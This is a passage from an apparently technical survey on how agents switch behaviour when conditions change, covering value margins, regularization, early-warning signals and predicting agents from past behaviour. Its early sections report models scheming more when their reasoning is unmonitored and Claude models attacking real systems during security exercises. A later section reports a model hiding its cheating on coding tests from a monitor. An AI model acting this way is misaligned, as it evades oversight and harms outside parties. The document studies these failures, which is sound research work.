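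Ruan and colleagues found that several models schemed more when told that someone would monitor their actions but not their reasoning. They suggest that the agents treat partial monitoring as a constraint to plan around. Alternatively, mentioning a monitor may introduce the idea of hiding something.

### When an agent should switch but doesn't

Agents can also fail to change course when conditions call for it. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. An agent that wanted to finish the exercise without harming outsiders should have stopped once it had good evidence that the systems were real.

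Claude Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that the system was real. The researchers later showed separate copies of the model the responses it had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79 percent of the responses to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly concluded that the system was real at only 1 percent of its steps.

The researchers then replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. In one test, the model said that its target might be real in about 88 percent of runs when given stronger evidence of this, up from 11 percent. But it went ahead about as often as before, in roughly 45 percent of runs. When the researchers added a line stating outright that the system was on the public internet, the model never continued by the original route, though in 22 percent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

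A threshold could explain these results. Suppose an agent gives some weight to avoiding harm to outsiders, but far too little. It assigns a value of 10 to finishing the exercise and −12 to harming a real outsider. If q is the probability that the target is real, continuing has an expected value of 10 − 12q, so the agent stops only when q is above about 0.83. Hints that raise q from 0.1 to 0.7 would change what the agent says about its situation but not what it does. An outright statement that the target is real would raise q above the threshold, and the agent would stop.

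In another experiment, the researchers inserted a reminder that the model must not interact with any system outside the exercise. The model stopped in 90 percent of runs when the reminder came just before its next step, but in only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier. This difference is harder to explain with a fixed objective, because the reminder gives the same information in either position and should have the same effect. Anthropic describes this as a "momentum effect", in which a model tends to continue what it has been doing.

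A second model, which Anthropic used only internally, tested at length whether the internet it had reached was real and wrongly concluded that this internet was a replica. Later it recognized the name of a real company and stopped its attack. When the researchers replayed the run from that moment, the model stopped within ten steps only 5.5 percent of the time. When they began its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, it stopped every time.

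This model's original target had shut down partway through the exercise. When the researchers gave the model an explicit way to abandon the task without a penalty, it did so in every run within four turns of discovering the shutdown. As with the reporting channel in *Instrumental Choices*, a new option changed the agent's behavior even though its assigned task was the same.

Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognized that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

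In July, Anthropic concluded that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September, it no longer trusted the models' own statements enough to draw that conclusion, and inferring an agent's beliefs from its behavior is also difficult. Anthropic did not find that any of the models had pursued goals beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what they had done.

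Anthropic also simulated the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 percent. The newer models did this only after stating that they were in a simulation. This was true, so the test doesn't show whether they would stop if the systems were real.

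## How far conditions can move before a known agent switches

Someone who knows an agent's objective and how its world works, and can compute the Q-value of every action, can work out a margin, an amount by which conditions can change in any direction without changing the best action. Nobody can calculate how close a language-model agent is to a switch without knowing its objective.

Let g be the value gap between the best and second-best actions in some state. If a change in conditions moves every Q-value by at most ε, then at worst the best action loses ε and the second-best gains ε. The best action therefore stays best as long as 2ε is less than g.

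To use this, you need to know how far a given change can move the Q-values. For changes in reward, Xu gives a standard bound in *The Policy Cliff*. If no reward changes by more than δ, no Q-value changes by more than δ/(1 − γ). The proof is short. A Q-value is one reward plus γ times the best score from the next state, so if D is the largest change in any Q-value, D is at most δ + γD. Rearranging gives the bound, and the best action is safe as long as

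δ < (1 − γ)g/2.

For a gap of 1, this margin is 0.05 at γ = 0.9 and 0.005 at γ = 0.99.

Some changes close the whole gap between the agent's best option and the next best. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent must choose one of two jobs to keep forever. The jobs pay 0.6 and 0.5 per step, so their discounted totals are 6 and 5, a gap of 1. If the first job's pay falls by 0.05 per step and the second's rises by 0.05, the two tie. Most changes shrink the gap less. Lowering a single payment by 0.05 shrinks it by at most 0.05, and an equal raise for both jobs leaves it at 1.

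The margin drops tenfold at γ = 0.99 partly because of scale. A more patient agent adds up more rewards, so a gap of 1 is a smaller part of its total score. The same two jobs would be worth 60 and 50 to this agent, and that gap of 10 brings the margin back to 0.05.

The sensitivity ranges for the bakery were exact, but they apply only when one price changes at a time. The margin applies even when every reward changes at once, but it often understates how far rewards can change before the agent switches. It also covers only a single state. To be sure that the whole policy stays the same, you need the smallest gap across all states, which may occur in a state the agent never visits.

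Possible errors in the computed Q-values reduce the margin. If each value could be off by 0.2, a computed gap of 1 might be only 0.6. The margin also applies only if the agent's options stay the same, so it does not cover a new option such as the courier's ford.

### When actions lead somewhere new

A change in the world may leave the rewards alone and alter where actions lead. Suppose it redirects at most a share p of the probability after any action. With p = 0.01, an action that used to reach the goal 90 percent of the time now reaches it between 89 and 91 percent of the time. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no Q-value moves by more than

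γp/(1 − γ)².

This is the *simulation lemma*, which researchers developed for agents that learn an imperfect model of their world. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) states it for one policy run in two slightly different worlds. The lemma also covers the best policy, because if no policy's score can move by more than some amount, the highest score can't either. For larger rewards, *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) gives a version that multiplies the bound by the largest possible reward.

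Requiring twice this bound to be less than g gives

p < (1 − γ)²g/(2γ).

For a gap of 1, that is about 0.56 percent at γ = 0.9 and 0.005 percent at γ = 0.99. The factor 1 − γ now appears twice because the agent can go off course at any step, and each time it may lose rewards at every later step. If rewards change as well, the two bounds are added together.

Lobel and Parr show that the lemma exaggerates large changes. It assumes that a new share p of the probability goes astray at every step, until more than all of it has done so. In fact, at least (1 − p)^t of the probability is still on its original course after t steps. Taking this into account, they get a bound of

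γp/((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γp))

when the rewards stay the same. At γ = 0.99 and p = 0.05, the old bound is 495, although no score can be above 100. The new one is about 83. For very small changes, the two are almost equal.

No smaller bound holds for every policy and every world. In the worst case, an agent receives a reward of 1 at each step but has a chance p of falling into a state that gives no reward forever. This chance works like the planning agent's risk h. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and the agent could instead choose a safe option with a reward of 0.9 per step. Without risk, the two options are worth 10 and 9. The new bound guarantees that the agent keeps the first option up to a risk of 0.58 percent, but the agent doesn't switch until 1.2 percent. The guaranteed threshold is lower because the bound also allows for the safe option to improve while the risky one gets worse.

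*Lipschitz Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Lecarpentier, Abel and colleagues, 2020) bounds the change in optimal Q-values directly. The bound weights each change in probability by the value of the state it leads to, so changes that affect only nearly worthless states count for little. Lecarpentier and colleagues want agents to reuse what they learned on earlier tasks. They consider their overall bound impractical for this purpose because finding the largest difference between two tasks can be as hard as solving both. This difficulty matters less to someone who already has a full model of the agent's world.

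All of these bounds work badly when small physical changes lead to slightly different states. A slightly faster treadmill might leave the agent a centimeter short of where it would have been after each step. If every position is a separate state, all of the probability moves to different states, and the bounds guarantee almost nothing even though the agent's prospects have hardly changed. It is then better to compute the Q-values at several belt speeds.

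### Why a tie makes the policy jump

When two actions tie, the margin is zero. This alone does not prove that the policy will jump, and Xu proves it by working backward. Suppose that actions a₁ and a₂ tie for best in some state and that the policy picks a₁. The effect of a changed reward is hard to follow, because each Q-value depends on later ones. So Xu changes the Q-values first, adding a small amount ε to that of a₂ and nothing to that of a₁. The next step is to find rewards that would produce these new Q-values:

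r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (expected best Q-value in the next state).

These rewards differ from the old ones by at most (1 + γ)ε. However small ε is, a₂ is now strictly better than a₁, so the policy jumps. The policy also jumps if the agent chooses at random between tied actions, since the probability of a₂ goes from 1/2 to 1.

This proof allows changes to the reward of any action in any state, but changes in the world are usually more restricted. If rain slows the bridge and the tunnel equally, the courier's tie at d = 10 remains. A change in the world breaks a tie only if it affects the tied actions differently. Ingebrand and colleagues give an example where a change always affects the actions differently. An agent on a line receives a reward of c times its position, so it should go right when c is positive and left when c is negative. If c is a market price, a change in the price can reverse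 the agent's direction without changing its objective.

Xu's bound on Q-values is easier to apply here because it covers any small change in reward, including one caused by a small change in price.

Xu suggests that the theory helps explain a language model's sudden reactions to small changes in a prompt, but the theorems only cover changes in reward. In Xu's model, the text so far is the state and the next token is the action, so a new prompt changes the state and leaves the reward function as it was.

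### How much this explains about language models

Xu also trained a 72-billion-parameter model on prompts about safety, human values and general tasks, with a separate reward model for each group. A second model had the same training except for a slight change to the safety reward model. A third used the original reward models but trained without about 200 ambiguous prompts. The second and third models performed very differently from the first on several tests of safety and human values.

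This shows that small changes in training can have large effects, but ties are only one possible cause. Xu describes the first modification only as slight, so it is hard to compare with a margin. Training runs vary by chance, as Xu acknowledges, and three models are too few to separate that variation from the effect of the changes. The training also included a small penalty for moving away from the starting model, which makes the exact best policy change steeply but continuously near a tie.

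Xu also uses the theory to explain other researchers' results. In one study, training on reasoning problems raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy in mathematics from 13.6 to 28.4 percent, but the share of prompts where it followed every instruction fell from 16.0 to 10.5 percent. Xu points out that the training rewarded only correct answers, so a correct answer scored the same whether or not it followed the other instructions. That seems right, but the model could also have kept following them without lowering its score. The theory therefore explains why the reward didn't prevent the decline, but not what caused it.

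In another case, researchers penalized a model whenever its written reasoning revealed that it was cheating on coding tests. The model learned to cheat without revealing it. Xu sees this as an abrupt change of policy, but notes that nobody knows how large the change in reward was. If it was large, hidden cheating may have become the best strategy without having been close to the best beforehand.

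The penalty on reasoning length that Xu describes as a tie-breaker can do much more than break ties. It is 0.0003 for each token above or below a target, so the penalty for missing the target by 1,000 tokens is 0.3, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Xu acknowledges that the theory still lacks systematic tests of its quantitative predictions.

### Spreading a switch out

Entropy regularization, which spread out the courier's choice of route, removes the jump. The size of its bonus for randomness depends on the *temperature* τ and on the *entropy* of the choice, which is highest when the agent spreads its probability evenly. With two actions, the agent takes the first with probability

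1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/τ)),

where Δ is the first action's Q-value minus the second's. The table shows how this probability changes as Δ moves from −0.01 to 0.01.

| Temperature τ | Probability at Δ = −0.01 | Probability at Δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| 0.01 | 26.9% | 73.1% |
| 0.001 | 0.005% | 99.995% |

Xu proves that if no reward changes by more than δ, the probability of any action changes by at most

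δ/(2τ(1 − γ)).

At γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.1, a change of 0.001 in the rewards moves a probability by at most 5 percentage points. At a change of 0.02, the bound reaches 100 points and so no longer limits the shift. The agent can still go from almost never taking an action to almost always taking it, but conditions have to move further. To raise the probability from 1 to 99 percent, Δ has to rise by about 9.2τ, which is 0.92 at τ = 0.1 but only 0.0092 at τ = 0.001. Most observers would see the switch at τ = 0.001 as a jump.

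However, the agent often takes worse actions. At τ = 0.1, it takes an action that is worse by 0.1 about 27 percent of the time. With n actions, it can lose up to τ ln n per step on average, or τ ln n/(1 − γ) in total. For two actions, τ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the total is about 0.69. Xu warns that a language model may become less decisive and sometimes produce subtly wrong text that scores almost as well as the best answer.

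The bonus is part of the objective, so a designer who adds it or changes τ gives the agent a new objective. Bonuses at later steps also count, so the agent may choose a route because it leads to many nearly equal options, which can move its indifference points.

*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) describes another benefit of regularizing a policy, which is that it protects the agent's score against an opponent who changes the rewards within certain limits. Weaker regularization protects the score against a smaller set of changes. This protection does not necessarily extend to other people.

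### The agent's loss and other people's

Suppose an agent's Q-values are 10.00 for action A and 9.99 for action B. To a bystander, A is worth 0 and B is worth −1,000. If a change in conditions lowers the agent's Q-value for A and raises its Q-value for B by just over 0.005 each, the agent switches to B. It gains almost nothing by switching, and the bystander loses 1,000.

Lobel and Parr show in general that if a change moves every policy's score by at most ε, an agent that keeps its old policy loses at most 2ε compared with switching to the new best one. The agent's scores don't provide a similar bound for the bystander.

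To bound the bystander's loss, you also need to know how each action affects the bystander. After a change of at most ε, only actions that were within 2ε of the best can become best. Suppose a third action, C, is worth 9 to the agent and −1,000,000 to the bystander. C can't become best until ε reaches 0.5. Anyone who can keep ε below 0.5 has to plan only for a loss of 1,000.

When the gap is small, a small change in conditions can also be enough to prevent the harm. If the agent's objective already counts money, a fine worth 0.05 for taking B widens the gap from 0.01 to 0.06 without changing the objective. However, whoever sets the fine has to know about B in advance.

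Making the agent's behavior smoother does not necessarily help the bystander. At τ = 0.1, the agent takes B about 47.5 percent of the time while A is still better, so the bystander's expected loss is already 475. If B becomes better by 0.01, the expected loss rises only to 525. At τ = 0.001, the same change raises it from about 0.05 to almost 1,000. The agent with τ = 0.1 is far more predictable, but it is also far more dangerous to the bystander before the switch.

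### Whether a switch gives warning

An exact optimizer keeps choosing the same action until it switches, even as its value gap shrinks, so its actions give no warning. An agent that randomizes gives some warning because it chooses the worse action more often as the gap shrinks. At τ = 0.1, it takes the worse of two actions 1 percent of the time when the gap is 0.46, 10 percent when it is 0.22, and half the time at the tie. An observer might need hundreds of choices made under nearly the same conditions to notice the early part of this rise.

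Ecologists look for a similar rise in variability before tipping points, such as the loading at which the lake's clean state disappears. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) reviews this work. Near many tipping points, an ecosystem recovers more and more slowly from disturbances, a pattern called *critical slowing down*. The effects of separate disturbances then overlap and add up, which increases variability.

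Suppose a fraction a of any disturbance to a lake remains a week later, and each week's weather adds a new random disturbance with a variance of 1. The variance of the lake's state settles at 1/(1 − a²), which is about 1.3 when a is 0.5, 5.3 when a is 0.9, and 50 when a is 0.99. As a increases, consecutive weekly measurements also become more alike, so their *autocorrelation* rises.

A lake can become more variable near a tipping point because its current state becomes less stable. An exact optimizer doesn't have that reason to become more variable before it switches plans. Its current plan may work as well as ever at the indifference point, where another plan has become equally good. A lake manager can therefore switch plans without any warning sign in the lake.

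Even in ecology, the signals are often unreliable. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, point out that a system's recovery doesn't always slow before an abrupt shift, and that it can slow when no such shift follows. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes add that some systems recover faster as a transition approaches.

*Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) explains how records of past collapses can mislead. Some systems collapse because of an unlucky run of shocks, even though no tipping point is approaching. The shocks push the system away from its usual state, so variance and autocorrelation can rise just before the collapse. Researchers who study only systems that collapsed may find these increases often and overestimate how well they predict collapse.

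*Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) examined long records of plant and animal plankton from nine lakes. Only 4 of the 18 lake-wide records fit the pattern of a tipping point. Most of the warning signals predicted transitions no better than chance, even though the researchers had chosen the data processing that made the signals look best. Signals that combined several species did slightly better than those based on one.

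*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) compares five honey bee colonies that collapsed after a mite infestation with five treated colonies that survived. Variance and autocorrelation often rose in both groups. The researchers measured how often each signal was stronger in a randomly chosen collapsing colony than in a randomly chosen survivor, where guessing would score 50 percent.

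| Signal in hive temperature | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 32% | 53% |
| Rising autocorrelation | 48% | 38% |
| Falling average temperature | 57% | 66% |

These percentages are rough because they come from only ten colonies, but the simplest measurement did best. Proverbio and colleagues also simulated a colony approaching collapse. They found no lasting statistically significant signal in one year of data, and even with far longer records the signals took about 1,600 days to become significant, too long to be useful to a beekeeper.

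The value gap is a more direct measure than variance, because a switch between existing options can't happen until the gap reaches zero. But a small gap can still cause a false alarm. The courier's delay might stay at 9.5 minutes for a year and never reach 10, and many near-ties are between actions that make no difference to anyone else. To learn how often a small gap leads to a harmful switch, you would also have to record the small gaps that didn't lead to one.

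## What past behavior reveals about choices in new conditions

You need the agent's Q-values to use the margins in the last section, but someone who buys or regulates an AI system may have only a record of what it did and what happened next. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study how much an observer can infer from such a record about the agent's choices under new conditions. They first assume that the record includes the agent's score for each outcome, so the observer knows the objective but not how the agent thinks the world works.

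Bellot and colleagues represent those beliefs as a *causal model*, which lists the relevant variables and gives a rule for how each one arises from its causes, including unobserved ones. An *intervention* replaces one of these rules, for instance by fixing a variable from outside. Pushing a barometer's needle down by hand is an intervention, and it doesn't bring rain even though a low reading is normally a sign of rain.

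An agent is *grounded* in its training environment if its model gives the right probabilities for everything that follows each action there. An agent that learned by trial and error is plausibly grounded. But two grounded agents can still predict different effects from the same intervention.

### Two models that fit the same data

In the paper's main example, an AI chooses between treatments A and B, trying to help as many patients as possible. Blood pressure, which is at level 0 or 1, also affects recovery. There are five equally common types of patient, and neither the AI nor the observer can tell them apart.

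| Type | Blood pressure | Recovers with A | Recovers with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | level 1 | no | yes |
| 2 | level 0 | no | yes |
| 3 | level 0 | yes | no |
| 4 | level 1 | yes | yes |
| 5 | level 0 | no | no |

A helps 40 percent of patients and B helps 60 percent, so the AI prescribes B. Now suppose that all patients start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at level 1. Nothing changes for types 1 and 4. The other three types never had level 1 in training, so the record doesn't show how they would respond. Here are two models that both match the training data perfectly:

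| Model | Recover with A and the drug | Recover with B and the drug |
|---|---|---|
| First | type 4 (20%) | types 1, 3, 4 and 5 (80%) |
| Second | types 2, 3, 4 and 5 (80%) | types 1 and 4 (40%) |

Two AIs have the same objective and the same past behavior, but the one with the first model keeps prescribing B, while the one with the second switches to A.

The record still narrows the possibilities. With the drug, A must help type 4 and fail type 1, so it helps between 20 and 80 percent of patients. B must help both types, so it helps between 40 and 100 percent. The *preference gap* of B over A is the score the AI expects from B minus the score it expects from A. This gap can be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and the gap of A over B can be as low as 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. The observer can rule out a treatment only if the other treatment's gap over it is positive even at its lowest. Both lowest values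 are negative, so the AI might choose either treatment.

### Which actions an observer can rule out

The paper's first theorem extends this calculation to any intervention that fixes some variables at a value z. Let c be what the agent sees when it chooses, and suppose that scores range from 0 to 1. For each action, the agent's expected score after the intervention lies between

L = E·P(c, z) / (P(c, z) + 1 − P(z))

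and

U = (E·P(c, z) + 1 − P(z)) / (P(c, z) + 1 − P(z)).

The observer can estimate every term from training cases where the agent took that action:

- P(z) is how often z occurred.
- P(c, z) is how often c and z occurred together.
- E is the average score when they did.
- 1 − P(z) is how often z did not occur, so that nobody saw what it would have done.

L is calculated as if all of those unseen cases would have led to situation c and a score of 0. U is calculated the same way, but with a score of 1. The observer can rule out an action exactly when its U is lower than some other action's L. Otherwise, some model fits all the data and makes the action best.

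In the medical example, the AI sees nothing before it chooses, so P(c, z) equals P(z) and both denominators are 1. For treatment A, E is 0.5 and P(z) is 0.4, which gives the same range of 0.2 to 0.8.

Bellot and colleagues call an agent *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one action, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one. With only two actions, the definitions are equivalent. With many actions, weak predictability may be enough for safety if the observer can rule out the dangerous action.

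Predictions are more precise when the new condition was already common in training, because fewer cases are unseen. Suppose level 1 had occurred in 90 percent of patients, with the same recovery rates among them. A would then help between 45 and 55 percent of patients who take the drug, and B between 90 and 100 percent. B's success rate would be at least 35 percentage points higher than A's, so the observer could be sure the AI would prescribe B. With these recovery rates, the observer can rule out A whenever level 1 occurs in more than two thirds of training cases.

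Behavior is harder to predict in a rare situation, even if the condition is common. If condition z held in 90 percent of all training cases, but situation c occurred together with z in only 10 percent of all training cases, the lower bound L and the upper bound U are 0.5 apart.

Training in several environments also helps predict the agent's choices. Suppose an intervention will fix two independent conditions, each of which held in half of the training cases. Both held in only a quarter of the cases, so the agent's behavior under both conditions is unseen in the other three quarters. If the agent also trained in an environment where the first condition always held, that share falls to half there. A second theorem shows how to choose the tightest limits from all the environments.

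### When the observer knows less

The second drug has a precisely known effect on blood pressure, but many changes are known only vaguely. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns only that something about patients' blood pressure has changed, the observer can't rule out any action, however much data there is.

Knowing some results of the change can help predict an agent's choices. Suppose the AI moves to an older population where 90 percent of patients have level 1, up from 40 percent, and nobody knows why. For patients with level 1, the gap for B over A could be as low as about −0.55, and the gap for A over B could be as low as −1. The formula for this case is cautious, so an agent may be predictable even when the formula can't show it.

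The paper also relaxes its assumptions about the agent. If the agent's probabilities for the training environment can be off by up to 0.1, the lowest gaps in the original example fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to about −0.55 and −0.88. Bellot and colleagues found the new values by random sampling, which can miss the extremes, and a direct calculation gives −0.6 and −0.9. If the agent detects only differences in score larger than some λ, the observer needs a gap above λ, not just above zero.

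The agent may also have learned a different goal from the one the observer measures. If the agent counts at least 90 percent of the patients who recover as successes, the lowest gaps are −0.64 and −0.82. This formula can never give a positive number, so the observer can't use it to rule out either treatment. To rule one out, the observer would also need to know how often the agent counts a failure as a success.

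Other knowledge tightens the limits. Patients who naturally have level 1 may differ from the rest in hidden ways, so the observer can learn little about other patients from their results. But if a recorded variable, such as age, accounts for all of those differences, the observer can use the results to predict how similar patients would respond to the drug.

### Inferring the goal

An observer who doesn't know the objective can try to work it out from behavior. Machine learning researchers call this *inverse reinforcement learning*, and economists have similar methods for studying people's choices. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields. One basic difficulty is that many reward functions produce exactly the same behavior. Take any reward r and give each state s an arbitrary number h(s). The new reward

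r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected h in the next state) − h(s)

leads to the same choices. Each step adds the discounted h of the state it leads to, and the next step subtracts it again. Over a whole path, only the h of the starting state remains, and it is the same for every action.

For example, a van at a fork can turn left to a depot or right to an empty lot. It receives a reward of 1 at the depot and nothing elsewhere, and γ is 0.9, so turning left is worth 0.9. If h is 1 at the depot and 0 everywhere else, the van's new reward is 0.9 for turning left and nothing at the depot. Turning left is still worth 0.9, so watching the van at this fork can't distinguish the two rewards. But if someone rebuilds the roads so that the right turn leads to the depot, a van with the first reward turns right and a van with the second still turns left.

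*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that after even a tiny change in where actions lead, two rewards that fit the old behavior can be as far apart as possible in the new environment, on a scale that reflects how much an agent could lose by optimizing one instead of the other. Suppose an action has two equally likely results. Adding 1,000 to the reward for one result and subtracting 1,000 from the other leaves the expected reward unchanged. If the probabilities then shift to 51 and 49 percent, the expected reward rises by 20, which could outweigh everything else the agent cares about. Larger numbers would make the effect arbitrarily large.

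Slightly wrong assumptions can mislead the observer too. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.95 waits ten steps for a reward of 2 instead of taking 1 now. An observer who thinks the discount factor is 0.9 will conclude that the later reward must be at least 2.87. If the wait falls to one step and the immediate reward rises to 2.2, this observer expects the agent to wait, because waiting seems to be worth at least 2.58. But waiting is worth only 1.9 to the agent, so it takes the 2.2. Skalse and Abate prove that the inferred reward can be far from correct however small the error in the discount factor, and that the same is true of errors about where actions lead.

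These are worst cases, and an observer often has good reason to dismiss a reward that adds and subtracts 1,000. Economists make predictions by assuming that preferences have a particular form. In one study that Rawat and Rust describe, researchers estimated Danish car owners' preferences under very high car taxes and used those estimates to predict the effects of lower taxes, which had little precedent. But if the assumed form is wrong, a model can fit past choices perfectly and still predict new ones badly.

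Experiments can also narrow down the goal. Watching the van once on the rebuilt roads would distinguish between its two possible rewards. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two environments are enough to identify the rewards, up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different effects in each. Some predictions are the same for every reward that fits the data, so the observer can make them without knowing which reward is correct.

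### Where real agents may not fit

The theorems of Bellot and colleagues require data on every action, including those the agent considers worse. An exact optimizer never takes those actions, so its record doesn't include that data. The researchers suggest that an agent may explore before it settles on a policy. An observer who starts watching after that exploration may have to find the results of the other actions in another source.

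An agent also has to choose consistently with its beliefs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes a test of this. The researchers ask a model for probabilities in some prompts and for decisions in others. They infer a single underlying belief from one kind of answer and check whether it predicts the other kind, including when the wording or subject changes. If it doesn't, knowing the model's beliefs may do little to help predict its behavior.

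If the objective changes along with the conditions, as it may when a language model gets a new prompt, none of these limits apply.

The observer also needs a complete list of the variables that matter. *Position* (2026), which argues for behavioral tests of AI systems, points out that language models are hypersensitive to nudges. If an observer records the task and the stakes but not the wording, the record can't explain a switch in behavior caused by a change in wording. The paper proposes changing one feature of the environment at a time to find out what causes a behavior.

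Bellot and colleagues also assume that there are no causal loops, which rules out feedback like that between algae and water plants in the lake. They derive their limits assuming unlimited data, so an observer with a short record should treat those limits with caution.

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) tests how well a short record of an agent's behavior predicts its actions in a new environment. Its method, ROTE, predicts an agent's actions by writing programs that could have produced its past behavior. The researchers showed ROTE 20 steps of a scripted agent, such as one that patrols counterclockwise, and then moved the agent to a different environment. ROTE predicted the next ten actions less accurately than in the original environment, but more accurately than the other methods tested. These agents followed simple scripts, so an agent that switches plans could be much harder to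 predict.

### What the agent's own model adds

An observer who can question an agent may learn more than one who only watches. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that you can recover an environment's transition probabilities from any agent that is good enough at reaching multi-step goals there.

One way to learn what an agent knows is to give it a choice between two goals and see which one it pursues. For example, to find out how often a lever opens a door, you could ask the agent to pull it 100 times and let it aim for either "the door opens at most k times" or "the door opens more than k times". A competent agent picks whichever is more likely. If you vary k and the agent's choice switches at about 30, the switch shows it has learned that the lever works about 30 percent of the time.

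For a transition with probability P, the error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

An agent's choices can be used to estimate P, the probability that an action leads to a given outcome. The theorem assumes that the agent can handle goals with up to n steps and reaches each one at least 1 − δ times as often as an optimal agent would. When P = 0.5, the error in the estimate is at most 0.1 for an optimal agent that can handle 51 steps, and also for an agent that is half as reliable but can handle 101 steps. Agents that care only about the immediate result of an action reveal nothing about P, because they can choose perfectly without knowing it. Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

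The proof covers only agents that can see the full state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses the case where they can't.

However, this method would not reveal which treatment the medical AI prefers when patients take the second drug, because it recovers the probabilities in the training environment, and both possible models agree on those. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to a new environment takes more knowledge than adapting to a new goal. The probabilities in one environment don't show which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, and the direction of causation can matter after an intervention.

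Researchers might learn more by reading the agent's *activations*, the numbers its neural network computes as it runs. This can uncover knowledge that the agent has but uses badly. But researchers have to fit their tools to a particular agent and environment, and may have to refit them if either changes. If they found that the medical AI had the second model, they would know that it expects 0.8 from A and 0.4 from B. They could then predict the switch and calculate the AI's value gap and margin.

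The observer could ask a language model what it would do, but Bellot and colleagues leave such answers out of their analysis because they may not match what the model does.

### Forecasting rare behavior

Developers often want to know whether a model will ever do something dangerous, even if they can't say what would trigger it. Ordinary testing gives only weak guarantees. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be about 0.3 percent, or 3,000 failures in a million uses.

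*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates the probability that each prompt produces bad behavior, which gives more information than recording only whether it did. The paper then examines how the highest probabilities grow with the number of prompts tested. Suppose the worst prompt in a hundred has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in a thousand has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, and the method assumes that it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The worst prompt in 10,000 should then have a probability of 10⁻², and the worst in 100,000 a probability of 10⁻¹.

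The researchers tested their forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability that any single prompt among 90,000 would produce such instructions, and 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. They also forecast how often models would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method. But answers to such questions may not reflect how a model acts when it has real tools.

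Jones and colleagues assume that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same source. They don't study what happens when conditions change, which is a major limitation for predicting switches. A courier who always takes the fastest route never uses the tunnel when the delay is below ten minutes, so tests in light traffic provide nothing to extrapolate from. The courier who chooses partly at random takes the tunnel about once in 22,000 trips when the delay is 9 minutes and once in 150 when it is 9.5. Extrapolating from these rising probabilities could predict that courier's switch if the tests include delays close enough to ten minutes.

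*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes several other ways to find rare behavior, including some that use a model's activations to guide the search. *PosteriorBench* (2026) evaluates methods that learn to produce realistic examples of a chosen behavior, so that developers don't have to wait for it to occur. No earlier training method beat a simple baseline, which samples from the model until the behavior appears and then trains a copy of the model on those examples. This baseline is hard to use for the rarest behaviors because it needs real examples to start from.
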